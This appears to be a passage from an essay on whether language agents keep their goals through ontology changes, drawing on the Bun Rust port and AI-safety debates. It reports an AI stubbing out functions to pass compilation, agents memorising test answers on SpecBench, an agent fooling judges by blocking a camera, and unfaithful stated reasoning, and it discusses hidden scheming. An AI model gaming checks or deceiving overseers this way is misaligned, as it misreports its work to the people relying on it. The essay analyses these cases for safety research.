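A software test is a simple anchor. It gives a program an input and compares the output with the expected one. The result doesn't depend on how the agent reorganises its ideas about the program. A proof checker is another anchor, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An agent may invent new concepts on the way to a theorem, but it still has to prove the statement it started with. These anchors resemble goals about an agent's own inputs, and they create a similar incentive to tamper.

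A person who answers the agent's questions can also be an anchor and, unlike a test, can learn about the discovery. After the striped frogs turned out to be two species, a test for "at least 500 striped frogs" would still pass at 520, but staff who learned of this could change the target. This assumes the agent can still tell whom to ask, which is usually easy.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

A large software project in May 2026 relied heavily on an anchor. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate these lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

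In Zig, programmers decide where to release each piece of memory, and many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from releasing memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler tracks how long each piece of memory stays valid, called its *lifetime*, and rejects ordinary code that uses memory after its lifetime has ended. The Zig code didn't state these lifetimes, so Claude had to work them out for every field of every data structure and record them in a table. Sumner also spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. The table and the guide connected the two languages roughly as de Blanc's φ connects two world models.

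Neither document could establish that the new program still did its job, so Sumner used Bun's existing tests. These were written in TypeScript and checked Bun's behavior, regardless of the language Bun itself was written in. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time, and when the new code could run, they used the failing tests as their list of things to fix. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on every platform and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running.

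As a safeguard beyond the tests, at least two copies of Claude reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw the changes without the author's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Still, Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, considers the tests crucial because they could serve as a "conformance suite", a standard that any version of Bun has to meet.

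This is good evidence that an anchor can hold a goal steady while the terms of the work change, but weaker evidence about ontological crises. Claude already knew both languages, and nothing it found cast doubt on what Bun was for. The agents also had the old program to compare with. Willison quotes another developer, Paul Dix, who thinks calling the job easy for that reason undersells the achievement, since AI can refine a very complex program if people build a good way to verify it. Dix may be right about software, but the agents could settle most questions about what the new Bun should do by checking the old one, and the reserve has no older system that handled the two species correctly.

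Even in Bun, part of the anchor depended on the old program. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting to check that it would report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. Someone had to work out what the test was for and choose a new number, which is a small case of rebinding. Sumner mentioned the new number, 200,000, in a reply to xiphias2, a Hacker News user who had accused the project of changing tests to make them pass. Sumner said the port had deleted no test files and removed no checks from existing tests. It had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding new tests. The user welcomed the answer but thought a separate set of changes for the tests would have been easier to review.

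The tests also missed some changes in meaning. On Bun's blog, Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things the translation broke), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different in each. Bun's Zig code used a command called "assert", which always runs the expression inside it. The translation used a similar Rust command, "debug_assert!", which leaves the whole expression out of the version that users receive. One of these expressions added a file to a list that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so the updates stopped working for some projects. The version for developers still worked, and the translation had passed every test.

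Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust these tests with a million lines of new code when they missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, but the question is fair, because tests only check the behaviour that somebody thought to test. But 19 known regressions is a modest number for a program of this size, and Sumner also relied on the reviewers.

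### Gaming the anchor

An agent may also find a way to pass a check without doing the work. This happened during the port, before any tests could run. Sumner wanted every part of the new program to compile, meaning that the Rust compiler would accept it. Claude achieved this partly by replacing functions that had errors with *stubs*, which compile but don't do the function's job, and it wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He could fix the problem because he was reading the output and knew what he had meant by "compile".

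*SpecBench* (2026) measures how often coding agents do this. Each task has a written specification, a set of tests that the agent can see, and a set that it can't. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that built what the specification describes should pass both sets, so the gap between its two scores is used to measure gaming. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

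Some of the gap probably reflects mistakes, because combining features is harder than building them separately. The memorised answers are harder to explain as mistakes. They also show how an anchor can make matters worse, because an agent whose effective goal is to pass the tests can pass every one without meeting the written specification.

Tests are harder to game if they are hidden or if the agent can't edit them. Proof checkers are better still, since a sound checker never accepts a false step. But a person must write the statement to be proved, and an agent can prove a statement that fails to capture what the person wanted. An agent can fool people more directly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was trained on human approval to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A language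 agent that reports to its staff also chooses what to show them. If the reserve agent asks, "The count is 520, so may I report the target as met?", the staff will probably say yes.

All these anchors are also limited because someone chose them before the discovery, using the categories of the time. The count of striped frogs was an excellent test until the letter arrived. To replace it, someone has to recognise that it no longer measures what they care about, and if no person does, the agent has to.

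### The model supplies the meaning

The agent's goal therefore depends on how the model reads the sentence in the file, even if that sentence never changes. A commenter on Herd's post recalled hearing about an early agent whose user told it to produce paperclips. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and the agent recognised the danger and started researching AI alignment instead. The commenter attributed this to the association with paperclips and to GPT-4's safety training. The story is second-hand, and many people would prefer the agent's choice to the instruction. But the written goal was still to produce paperclips, and the model's training determined what the agent did with it.

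Working out the goal's meaning afresh each time lets the model respond to a discovery, but it can also lead to different answers at different times. The reserve agent might decide on Monday to protect the 40 rarer frogs, then on Thursday, with different memories in its prompt, count all the frogs together and find no cause for concern. A scaffold could save Monday's reading in the goal file, but then the model would have written part of its own goal, and a mistaken reading would persist as reliably as a correct one.

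Whoever writes a goal can reduce the problem by including the reason for it. "Keep at least 500 striped frogs alive, so that they don't die out here" gives the model much more information than the number alone. The reason rules out treating 500 of one species and none of the other as a success, though it doesn't specify how to divide a limited budget between the two. Including it takes almost no effort, and this is probably the most useful practical advice from the argument.

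Readable plans help less than they might seem to. A person who hadn't seen the laboratory's letter would approve "Count is 520, target met, no action needed." A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 followed a hint in the prompt and then justified their answers without mentioning it. They reply that GPT-4 didn't do this when they tried similar prompts, and that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints. The second reply is hard to accept for an agent that reads email and web pages, because its scaffold routinely puts other people's text into its prompts.

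### Models that know they are agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a future model, "GPT-10", that develops goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals instead. They think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and it has no information about how the scaffold works. Because its weights stay fixed, any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory files, where people could read it.

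When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted an earlier version online, a commenter objected that training in effect tells a model it will be part of an agent, because developers adjust the model according to how it behaves on fairly long tasks. Kirk-Giannini asked the commenter to imagine being a model that answers hundreds of thousands of unrelated users and immediately forgets each one. He asked how such a model could tell that a request to rate the importance of some sentences came from an agent, let alone plan to manipulate that agent. The commenter answered that developers would train separate models to be agents and give them the background in the prompt. Kirk-Giannini replied that this would be a different kind of system, and that he and Goldstein had claimed only that some ways of building a language agent are safer.

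Developers have since done what the commenter predicted. They now train models specifically to work as agents, and prompts often describe the agent's role in detail. In the Bun project, Sumner asked Claude to prepare a file "for other claudes to look at". Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early as it neared its context limit also suggests that a model can react to the conditions its scaffold creates. This evidence removes one reason for thinking that current models couldn't have secret plans, though it doesn't show that they do. Detecting such plans therefore depends more on people reading the memory files.

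Training a model to plan by reinforcement learning may also weaken the argument in a more ordinary way. In the design Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, the scaffold does much of the planning in steps that people can inspect, and the model has never been rewarded for completing the agent's tasks. Once developers reward it for completing tasks, the model may come to favour whatever went along with the reward, such as tests that pass or reports marked "done", and these tendencies could affect how it interprets the written goal. If the model also does more of its planning internally, people have fewer written steps to check.

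This training could also help with rebinding if developers rewarded models for noticing that an instruction had become ambiguous and asking about it. Without some training, the reserve agent might never recognize what the laboratory's letter means for its goal. The wrong training might teach it to recognize this but still choose the interpretation that lets it report success.

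## The case that current models lack something needed

In the optimistic case, the language model still has to do the hardest work. The scaffold can show it the sentence about 500 striped frogs as often as needed, but the model has to detect that the sentence has become ambiguous, work out what the staff wanted, and keep to that interpretation for months. Sceptics doubt that current models can do this, however good the scaffold is. They disagree about what is missing, but the main candidates are a lasting internal state that updates through learning, an internal search over outcomes, a goal stored separately from the agent's beliefs, and a learned sense of how good or bad things are.

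Most of these sceptics were writing about larger questions, such as whether language models will ever match human intelligence. Something current models lack could matter a great deal for matching human intelligence and still do little to help an agent keep its goals after its world model changes.

### A state that lasts and learns

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language agents as normal agents because the underlying models have four features. A language model is stateless, so it retains nothing from one prompt to the next unless the scaffold supplies a record. It is stochastic, choosing each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It is sensitive to wording, so a slight rephrasing can shift the result. It also receives information about the world only as text, which may blur or leave out something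 important.

All this makes it hard to say in what sense the same agent exists from one step to the next, let alone whether it has the same goal. A question helps determine which categories a language agent uses, whereas it would leave a traditional agent's state unchanged. Suppose the laboratory's letter begins by saying that the reserve's 520 striped frogs include two species. The model might go on treating striped frogs as one group with two subdivisions. If the letter instead begins by saying that only 40 of the second species remain, the model might treat them as two groups from the start. On this view, the agent rebuilds its ontology with every prompt rather than changing it once.

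Perrier and Bennett accept that memory makes agents more coherent, but the model receives a memory as more text in its prompt, and nothing forces its next answer to agree with that text. Tools leave a log of what the agent did, but the model still writes each command as text and could write a different one next time. A planning module records the state of the plan as text, where an ordinary program would update a variable, and one contradictory entry can corrupt every later step. Perrier and Bennett conclude that scaffolds reduce these problems, and conjecture that eliminating them would require giving up some of the versatility that makes language models useful.

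They also consider the reply that people and companies change too. They answer that a person stays the same person however others describe them, and that a company persists through stable legal practices. The company is an awkward example for their argument, because it can pursue one purpose for a century even if all its employees leave. Its charter and accounts outlast them. A scaffold with a protected goal file, a complete log and a rule about who may edit them is much the same kind of institution. A scaffold can also manage random variation by running the model several times and acting on the majority answer.

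But a vote can't fix a mistake that all the copies share. If the model tends to read "striped frogs" as one group, ten copies will agree on 520. Statelessness can explain why an agent's reading of its goal varies, but a consistent reading could still be wrong every day. Perrier and Bennett consider the practical effect largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure how well each scaffold preserves an agent's properties.

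The more serious worry is that notes are a poor substitute for learning. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, discuss AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a system would have to learn new skills as well as new facts, as the project's scientists did when they invented Monte Carlo methods to calculate difficult integrals. Gillen and Barnett imagine a research assistant that forgets everything after the equivalent of four hours' work, so it would spend each stretch catching up and never get to anything new.

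How much a memory file helps a language agent depends on the discovery. Any current model can use a note such as "Two species, 480 and 40", but a new physics wouldn't fit on one line. One proposed test would train a large model on everything except general relativity, then give it a textbook on the subject and ask it to do research that a competent graduate student could do. Its proposer expected the model to manage the routine calculations but fail to find the right way to set up a problem. The test can't be run on commercial models because they have all been trained on text about relativity.

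*Continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, is what would help here. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Vladimir Nesov wrote that the lack of it clearly kept language models from being generally intelligent. He thought developers might add it without making models larger, though nobody knew how hard that would be.

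A scaffold can't supply continual learning by itself, because it doesn't change the weights. At most, it could collect training data and start a training run. That would help the agent think in its new ontology, but it would also create a new risk to the goal. At present, the same model reads the goal file before and after the laboratory's letter. If the weights changed with experience, the model reading the file would change too. Looking back on the report, Gillen wrote that people usually overlook this. He thinks of a general AI as "a dynamic system that learns and grows", and training doesn't determine how it will grow.

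### Search over outcomes

People often decide what to do by imagining where different actions would lead and looking for one that gets them what they want. Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that nothing of this kind happens inside a language model. He pictures the model as a collection of reflexes, which may be very abstract and respond to very abstract patterns.

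Ruthenis took much of this picture from researchers he disagreed with, who were optimistic about AI safety. They had argued that nothing inside a language model secretly plots toward goals of its own, and that training would remove anything of the sort that began to form. Ruthenis accepted both claims but concluded that such a model is not a general intelligence. Humans can plot, and he thinks the same ability makes them good at overcoming obstacles in general. In his view, a system without that ability is both safe and limited for the same reason. He said that a language model a thousand times larger would be safe if developers kept the same training setup, but predicted that it would make no great scientific discoveries on its own.

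Reflexes work when a situation resembles the ones that formed them. At the reserve, adding up the column for striped frogs is a reflex that worked well for a year. An agent that compared outcomes would ask what happens to the frogs if it does nothing, and would see that one species might disappear. Gillen and Barnett give another reason to expect capable agents to compare outcomes. Nobody can prepare a response to every obstacle in advance, so it takes less computing to store the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle turns up.

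But search only works if the agent can recognise a good outcome, and a change of ontology can take that ability away. The diamond maximiser had unlimited computing power and still pursued the wrong carbon. Search would help the reserve agent pursue a goal it had already reinterpreted, and might show that an old plan would now have bad results, but it wouldn't determine what "striped frogs" should refer to.

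A scaffold may supply the search. In the comments on Ruthenis's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that an agent could reason about consequences in readable text. A model produces each piece of text in a *forward pass*, one run of calculations through its layers. Even if a single pass is too short to compare plans, the agent can write out a plan, read it back and write down what would follow. Greenblatt gave around a 15% chance that AI would become able to automate research and development while its forward passes remained this weak. He considered that possibility hopeful because people could then read any plotting, if the models didn't hide messages in the text.

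Another commenter put the chance much higher. Theoretical results show that writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve in a single pass. The commenter could also imagine excellent researchers who do nearly all their conscious thinking in inner speech.

Ruthenis conceded that his title was overstated but kept his main point, that the calculations in today's models may lack something essential to general intelligence. He allowed in the discussion that a language model in a clever enough scaffold might achieve general intelligence, but he expected this to take too much computing to be practical and pointed to the repeated failures of Auto-GPT.

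Greenblatt's objection on this point has grown stronger, because developers now train models to reason at length in text before they act. For the reserve agent, it would be enough to list the possible plans in writing, note what each would do to both species, and compare them. It's less certain that the agent would list the species separately, since a written search covers only the consequences the model chooses to write down.

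### The prediction and the proofs of 2026

Ruthenis returned to the subject in *A Bear Case* (2025), before most of this had happened. He defined real agency as staying on target over long chains of inference, even after the task has become very complex to describe using the patterns the agent started with. This is close to goal robustness. He thought language models were hardly more agentic than in 2022 and had merely memorised more patterns. He expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable tools in fixed settings, but expected them to fail when moved to others. He also thought scaffolds added almost nothing, because if the models had even the beginnings of agency, the crude Auto-GPT of 2023 would have brought it out.

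He gave the example of software agents, which he said broke down once a program became complex. The translation of Bun is strong evidence against that claim. He also expected that AI would not "solve" mathematics, and said that if it did, his other predictions might fail too.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level mathematics questions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits her January prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she concluded that her prediction was wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

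Results like these count against Ruthenis's 2023 prediction that models would make no great discoveries. He has a partial defence, because he was talking about models trained as they were at the time, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. But *A Bear Case* covered that kind of training, and he expected little from it. The other part of his prediction, that such models wouldn't invent whole new fields, is harder to judge.

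Some sceptics reply that AI proofs have contained little that is conceptually new. A specialist with the right background can follow one straight away, they say, without having to learn new ways of thinking, as the best mathematicians' great work requires. If AI agents in general only recombined existing concepts, they would rarely bring about a change of ontology by themselves, though they could still do so gradually, through many small steps.

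Ruthenis had proposed a more demanding test in 2023, when someone asked what would change his mind. In this test, an AI with the goal of writing a piece of analytical software runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. It recognises that the problem is unsolved instead of inventing an answer, and develops new theory in layers, each using concepts from the one below. Then it returns to the software, which works because of the new theory. He wanted to see this happen often and in many fields, because a single success might be a fluke.

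This tests an agent's hold on its goal better than proving a famous theorem does, because the purpose comes from outside the mathematics and the agent has to keep it in view while working through the mathematics. Proving a theorem that somebody else has stated tests only the mathematical work in the middle. The agents of 2026 may well be able to do the steps before and after it, but proving a theorem doesn't show that they can.

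Ruthenis said in the discussion under Zvi's article in September 2025 that, after using language models for mathematics and programming, he was surer than ever that they would not become generally intelligent. He gave roughly a 20% chance that they would transform the world anyway. To explain how both could be true, he imagined a flowchart that lists a sensible action for every possible series of observations. If it were infinitely large, it would behave exactly like an intelligent being without working like one. A finite flowchart would approximate that behavior, less accurately the smaller it was. He compared today's AI companies to Cyc, a project that spent 2,000 person-years entering some 30 million statements about the world by hand, in the hope that general intelligence would emerge.

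The flowchart illustrates the danger to a goal well. When the ontology changes, a finite chart is most likely to have no entry, or to have an entry for something that only looks similar. But the comparison doesn't establish how large the chart is. Biologists have found thousands of times that one species was really two, and models are trained on accounts of many of these discoveries, so the striped frogs may resemble cases in their training data.

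Ruthenis has kept to his main view in 2026. When a reader pointed out that new models were getting better at the video game Pokémon, he replied that the game itself keeps a player on course, because its steps are fixed and its state stops the player from going backwards or wandering off. He considers the hard tasks to be those in which an agent has to work out for itself how to divide up the problem and notice when it has drifted. Another reader cited AI work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and argued that keeping the agents on track must have been an important part of the achievement, since thousands of them had worked in parallel.

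### What a theorem keeps fixed

Both readers had a point about persistence, but Ruthenis's remark about Pokémon also applies to theorems. A formal statement spells out every term through definitions that lead down to a few axioms. An agent can therefore fill a hundred pages with entirely new concepts, and completely change its picture of the problem, without having to reinterpret its goal. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Jeremy Avigad as saying that companies are so interested in this field because they see general intelligence as a combination of the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. In a proof, that precision comes from outside the model and makes rebinding unnecessary.

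The proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that language agents can search widely and stay on a task for a long time, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent can recognise its goal after the terms used to state it have changed.

Mathematics contains problems of that second kind. Gillen and Barnett mention the integral as an example of knowledge that had to build on itself. Newton and Leibniz could calculate with integrals in the 17th century, but there was no rigorous definition until Riemann gave one in the 19th. Until then, "the area under a curve" was a goal stated in an informal ontology, and a definition had to preserve what people wanted from it.

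Riemann's definition of the integral and Lebesgue's later one agree on all the ordinary curves that people had in mind earlier, but they differ on a function that equals 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else. This function has no integral under Riemann's definition and an integral of 0 under Lebesgue's. The old examples can't be used to choose between the definitions, just as the old frog counts can't be used to choose between the two species, so mathematicians had to consider what they wanted integrals for. A convincing test of rebinding in mathematics would give an AI a similarly informal goal in a field where nobody had yet settled the definition. Experts would then have to judge whether its choice was what they had been looking for, because a proof checker couldn't.

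### A goal stored apart from beliefs

An agent that can search and remember may still behave well for reasons that will no longer hold once it makes a new discovery. Gillen and Barnett trace this problem to *behavioural training*, their term for any method that runs a model, gives feedback on what it does and adjusts it accordingly. Nearly all AI training works this way. The feedback is based only on behaviour, and different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour.

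One example is an AI that learns to solve puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the program that checks its solutions. Its trainers catch it cheating and penalise it, hoping it will place less value on solutions it gets that way. But the training could also give it a false belief that cheating doesn't work.

A hypothetical example shows why the trainers can't tell. Suppose an agent scores each option by multiplying its chance of success by the value the agent places on the result. An honest solution is certain to succeed, and the agent values its result at 5.

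| | Value of a successful cheat | Believed chance that it works | Score for cheating | Score once it learns that the chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the intended goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent with a false belief | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

Both agents solve the puzzle honestly at first, because their scores for cheating, 0.9 and 1, are lower than the score of 5 for solving it honestly. When the second agent learns the truth, its score for cheating rises to 9 and it cheats, though its goal hasn't changed. Training had made it behave honestly by giving it a false belief instead of a different goal, so evidence against that belief was enough to change its behavior.

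A change of ontology revises many beliefs at once, so it is likely to expose such substitutions. Before the laboratory's letter, one agent might have cared about the frogs' survival, and another about a high count, which it believed was what the staff wanted. Both would have repaired the same fences, but they would respond differently to the letter.

Gillen and Barnett describe another weakness that applies even better to language agents. An AI might take its goal from what it observes, for instance by reading a description of each new puzzle. This works in training, where the tasks are short and similar. In a longer task, the AI might read text that resembles a puzzle description and adopt a goal that nobody gave it. A language agent receives both its goal and new information as text. If the laboratory's letter ended with "the priority now is to maintain overall numbers", the reserve agent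 might mistake a geneticist's opinion for an instruction from the staff.

The agent would need to store its goal separately from its world model and have a way to connect the goal to something in the new model when the world model changes. Separate storage alone isn't enough, since De Blanc's agent had it and its goal still failed after the switch.

A scaffold can keep goals in one file and notes about the world in another. On Gillen and Barnett's account, this may not provide the needed separation, because beliefs and goals may be thoroughly mixed in the trained model that reads the files and acts on them. A scaffold can also label each text with its sender, which should help with the geneticist's remark, but the model still has to use the label correctly. And even if the scaffold keeps the goal file unchanged, the model can respond to something else without anyone noticing.

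In the discussion under the report, a reader saw two problems with reconnecting a goal to a new world model. One was that an AI might fail to carry its goal over at all. If it valued warmth and then learned that there are only moving particles, it might conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring. The reader thought a sufficiently intelligent and reflective AI would see that warmth corresponds to the motion of particles, but could lose some of its values before it did.

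Second, the old concept may not contain enough information to determine the new one. Almost any mind that studies forests will end up with something like our concept of a tree. But people extend "happiness" to new cases by drawing on feelings and intuitions that an AI may not have, so an AI could follow its original concept faithfully and still extend it in a way that no person would.

One of the report's authors agreed both problems were important but wasn't sure rebinding was the right approach. He said he kept getting stuck on how an ontology should work. Language models are probably better able to handle these problems than the AI the reader had in mind, because they learned the word "happiness" from people who were using it. That helps more with the second problem than the first.

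Gillen and Barnett's argument is stronger as a warning against inferring goals from good behaviour than as a forecast. They list many ways in which a trained goal could differ from the intended one. Any one of them would be enough to produce the wrong goal, but listing them doesn't show how often they occur. Varied training rules out some of them. If the trainers also tested the puzzle-solving AI in cases where it knew that cheating would work, they would detect the agent with the false belief. Gillen and Barnett answer that a new problem always goes beyond the training cases, and that nothing corrects a mistaken goal as the AI learns more. That last claim looks too strong for language agents, which can reread the instruction and ask its author what it meant, although this helps only if they care about the answer.

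They were also writing about AI much more capable than anything available in January 2024. They thought GPT-4 pursued outcomes only in situations close to its training data. Today's agents are considerably closer to the systems they described, so their argument is more relevant now.

### A learned sense of value

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain can teach us about AI safety, starts from how people keep wanting things as their ideas change. In his account, the brain learns a world model by predicting what will happen. It also learns a *value function*, which rates how good or bad each thought or plan seems. These ratings develop from innate rewards such as food, pain and the approval of other people, and they keep changing throughout life.

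When a brain like this forms a new concept, the concept comes with connections to older ones, and some of their value spreads to it, so the brain never needs a formula to translate its goals. A ranger who loves the striped frogs and reads the laboratory's letter will probably feel alarm about the 40 before working out any definition of the goal. The alarm comes from what the ranger already feels about small numbers and extinction. Later experience can strengthen or correct the new feeling.

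Byrnes argues that language models are different because most of their abilities come from imitating text that people wrote. A model can write what an alarmed ranger would write, but it has no value function of its own that goes on learning from how things turn out. In 2025 he also wrote that he expects language models to keep struggling with tasks that depend on many connected ideas that aren't on the internet and must therefore fit in the context window. Someone who builds a new company or a new kind of software accumulates hundreds of such ideas, and a new ontology is also a collection of them.

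Developers could imitate a value function in a scaffold by having a second model rate every plan. If that model was trained on a wide range of writing about conservation, it will probably rate the survival of the 40 frogs highly, and that may be enough for the reserve. But it would not learn from its mistakes. If its ratings led to a bad year for the frogs, the same weights would produce next year's ratings, with at most a note about what went wrong. Developers could retrain the rating model on the staff's reactions, but then they would be building the ingredient that Byrnes considers missing. The improvement would come from training, and the scaffold would only deliver the data.

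His argument explains how an agent could have preferences in any ontology it adopts, but it doesn't show that they would be the preferences it started with. Value spreads along whatever connections the agent happens to make, and later rewards reshape it. The ranger who is alarmed about the 40 frogs might, after years of studying them, come to care more about the health of the ponds than about either species. We might think the ranger had grown wiser, but if an agent changed in the same way, the staff who gave it a target number of frogs might say it had abandoned the goal.

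## The case that no agent carries a goal unchanged into new concepts

It is hard to say whether the ranger who came to care more about the ponds than the frogs kept a goal or lost one. The third position holds that every agent, human or artificial, faces this difficulty. People write a goal using the concepts they have, and those concepts leave some questions open because nobody has had reason to ask them. When a discovery raises one of these questions, the old goal doesn't contain the answer, so part of its new meaning has to be chosen.

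If this is right, a scaffold can't guarantee that a goal stays exactly the same, and neither can continual learning, search or a value function.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Arbital illustrates the point with the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent that tries to turn the universe into diamond. Until the agent learns about neutrons, it has no reason to distinguish one kind of carbon from another. Afterwards it can tell ordinary carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. The agent could know every physical fact about both kinds and still be unable to tell whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts towards its goal, because its original concept of carbon did not distinguish them.

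People face a similar question about the word "person". We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees have some of the same parts. According to Arbital, they have a similar brain with a smaller frontal cortex, and they can feel empathy and plan ahead but lack recursive language, the ability to nest one phrase inside another. People who agreed on these facts could still disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person, because the question is how much we should care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefined "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities would be deciding how much to care about them, perhaps without realising it.

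Rebinding is therefore partly a value judgement, even when a formula obscures this. De Blanc's φ would also assign chimpanzees some degree of personhood, but the degree would be whichever made the two world models' predictions agree best, and predictive agreement is a strange basis for answering a moral question.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI system can also cause the change in concepts itself. Suppose developers train a model to be honest, and millions of people then use it to write. Whether a person or a machine wrote a text becomes an ethical question, which it wasn't when the developers defined honesty. A more careful definition wouldn't have helped much, because the distinction didn't yet matter to anyone. The argument is mainly against fixing values in advance, so it is less of a problem for an agent that can consult its developers.

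### Which values survive

These examples concern single words. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asks how many of our values would survive a much better understanding of the world. He starts with people who dislike betting, some of whom will turn down a bet they are sure to win. This could be a preference they are willing to give up winnings to satisfy, though an economist might call it irrational. But anyone who thinks carefully about uncertainty will notice that every action, including crossing the road, is a kind of bet, so "not betting" no longer describes anything a person could do.

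Ngo worries that few human values will fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology. In his account, evolution gave us innate drives that roughly tracked genetic fitness. We learn rules of thumb for satisfying those drives, then generalise them into values. These rules use messy concepts, which tend to stop making sense when we understand them deeply. He suggests that even happiness might not make much sense as a concept to someone who fully understood minds.

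One commenter objected that betting still differs from buying groceries, which carries little risk for a moderate reward, so a category can be useful and worth caring about without being fundamental. Another pointed out that happiness is part of useful models of human beings. If future decision-makers switched to models without it, they would be overriding this commenter's preferences about what should count as a preference. Both objections seem right to me, though neither shows how many values could be preserved this way.

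Thane Ruthenis, the sceptic about language models, took the opposite view from Ngo in the same discussion, arguing that real values survive any change of ontology. In his examples, people who stopped believing in souls still valued people but redefined what they valued, and someone who loses faith in God may discover that they had valued a sense of purpose, which they can now pursue directly. Ruthenis even suggested defining values as whatever survives such changes, but under that definition no change could count as evidence against his claim.

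Another commenter imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and learns that nothing in its universe can have experiences. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to this robot but saw no problem for his theory. The robot has kept its goal, but its builder would get nothing from that.

In a companion essay, *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo treats the matter as one of degree. As ontologies improve, people's values could converge or move apart. He gives an example of each:

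- An egoist cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both come to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree, so that some future people will be partly the egoist. A reasonable egoist will start to care about those people, which brings the two sets of values closer together.
- Two people both refuse to coerce others. They then come to see their own minds as groups of competing parts. One decides that using guilt to force yourself to work is also coercion, and the other decides that it isn't. They began with almost the same values and now differ.

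Both examples assume that people translate their values reasonably. Without that requirement, anyone could pretend to have the old ontology and carry on as before. But standards of reasonableness also depend on an ontology, since they use concepts such as "belief" and "preference", which psychology may revise. Ngo expects further discoveries to improve our understanding of rationality without ever completing it. He is more hopeful that people will agree on what is rational than on what is moral.

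### The 2026 debate about intelligence and goals

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might want only to make paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, April 2026) disputes a strong version of this thesis. It argues that intelligence and goals can't be independent, because agents express their goals in an ontology and greater intelligence changes that ontology.

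Lumpenspace accepted that a brilliant agent devoted to making paperclips is possible, but doubted that one would emerge from training and competition. Such an agent would have to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of each new physics it learned, and defend the goal even after learning that it was an accident of training. Rivals that didn't have to do this would have an advantage. Lumpenspace expected the winners to care increasingly about intelligence itself, and offered human history as weak evidence, since an urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the cosmic microwave background.

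Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones will win a competition. Several added that AI safety researchers already consider it hard to keep a goal through a change of ontology. Lumpenspace answered that this difficulty should then apply to bad goals as well as good ones. That is fair, but it doesn't show that goals move toward intelligence. One reader noted that ants do very well by fitting their surroundings closely, and that large numbers of simple agents that need few resources might outcompete clever ones.

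Another critic questioned whether new ontologies change goals. Physics students learn that the world is very different from how it looks, the critic argued, yet a course in quantum mechanics doesn't usually change their taste in art or their interest in sex. Someone replied that losing faith in God certainly can change a person's goals, and that discoveries about personal identity may be more disruptive than discoveries about matter. Lumpenspace objected that a physics course doesn't make students vastly more intelligent. The critic answered that this missed the point, because lumpenspace had argued that intelligence changes goals *by* changing the ontology, and the students' ontology had changed.

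The students show that a large change of ontology need not change a goal, though other changes still might. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) suggests an explanation, which is that in practice people keep their old ontology and goals and add rules for when to use the new physics. A student can calculate with quantum mechanics in the laboratory and still think about dinner in terms of food and friends. On this account, the student's goals survive because they never have to be restated in the new ontology.

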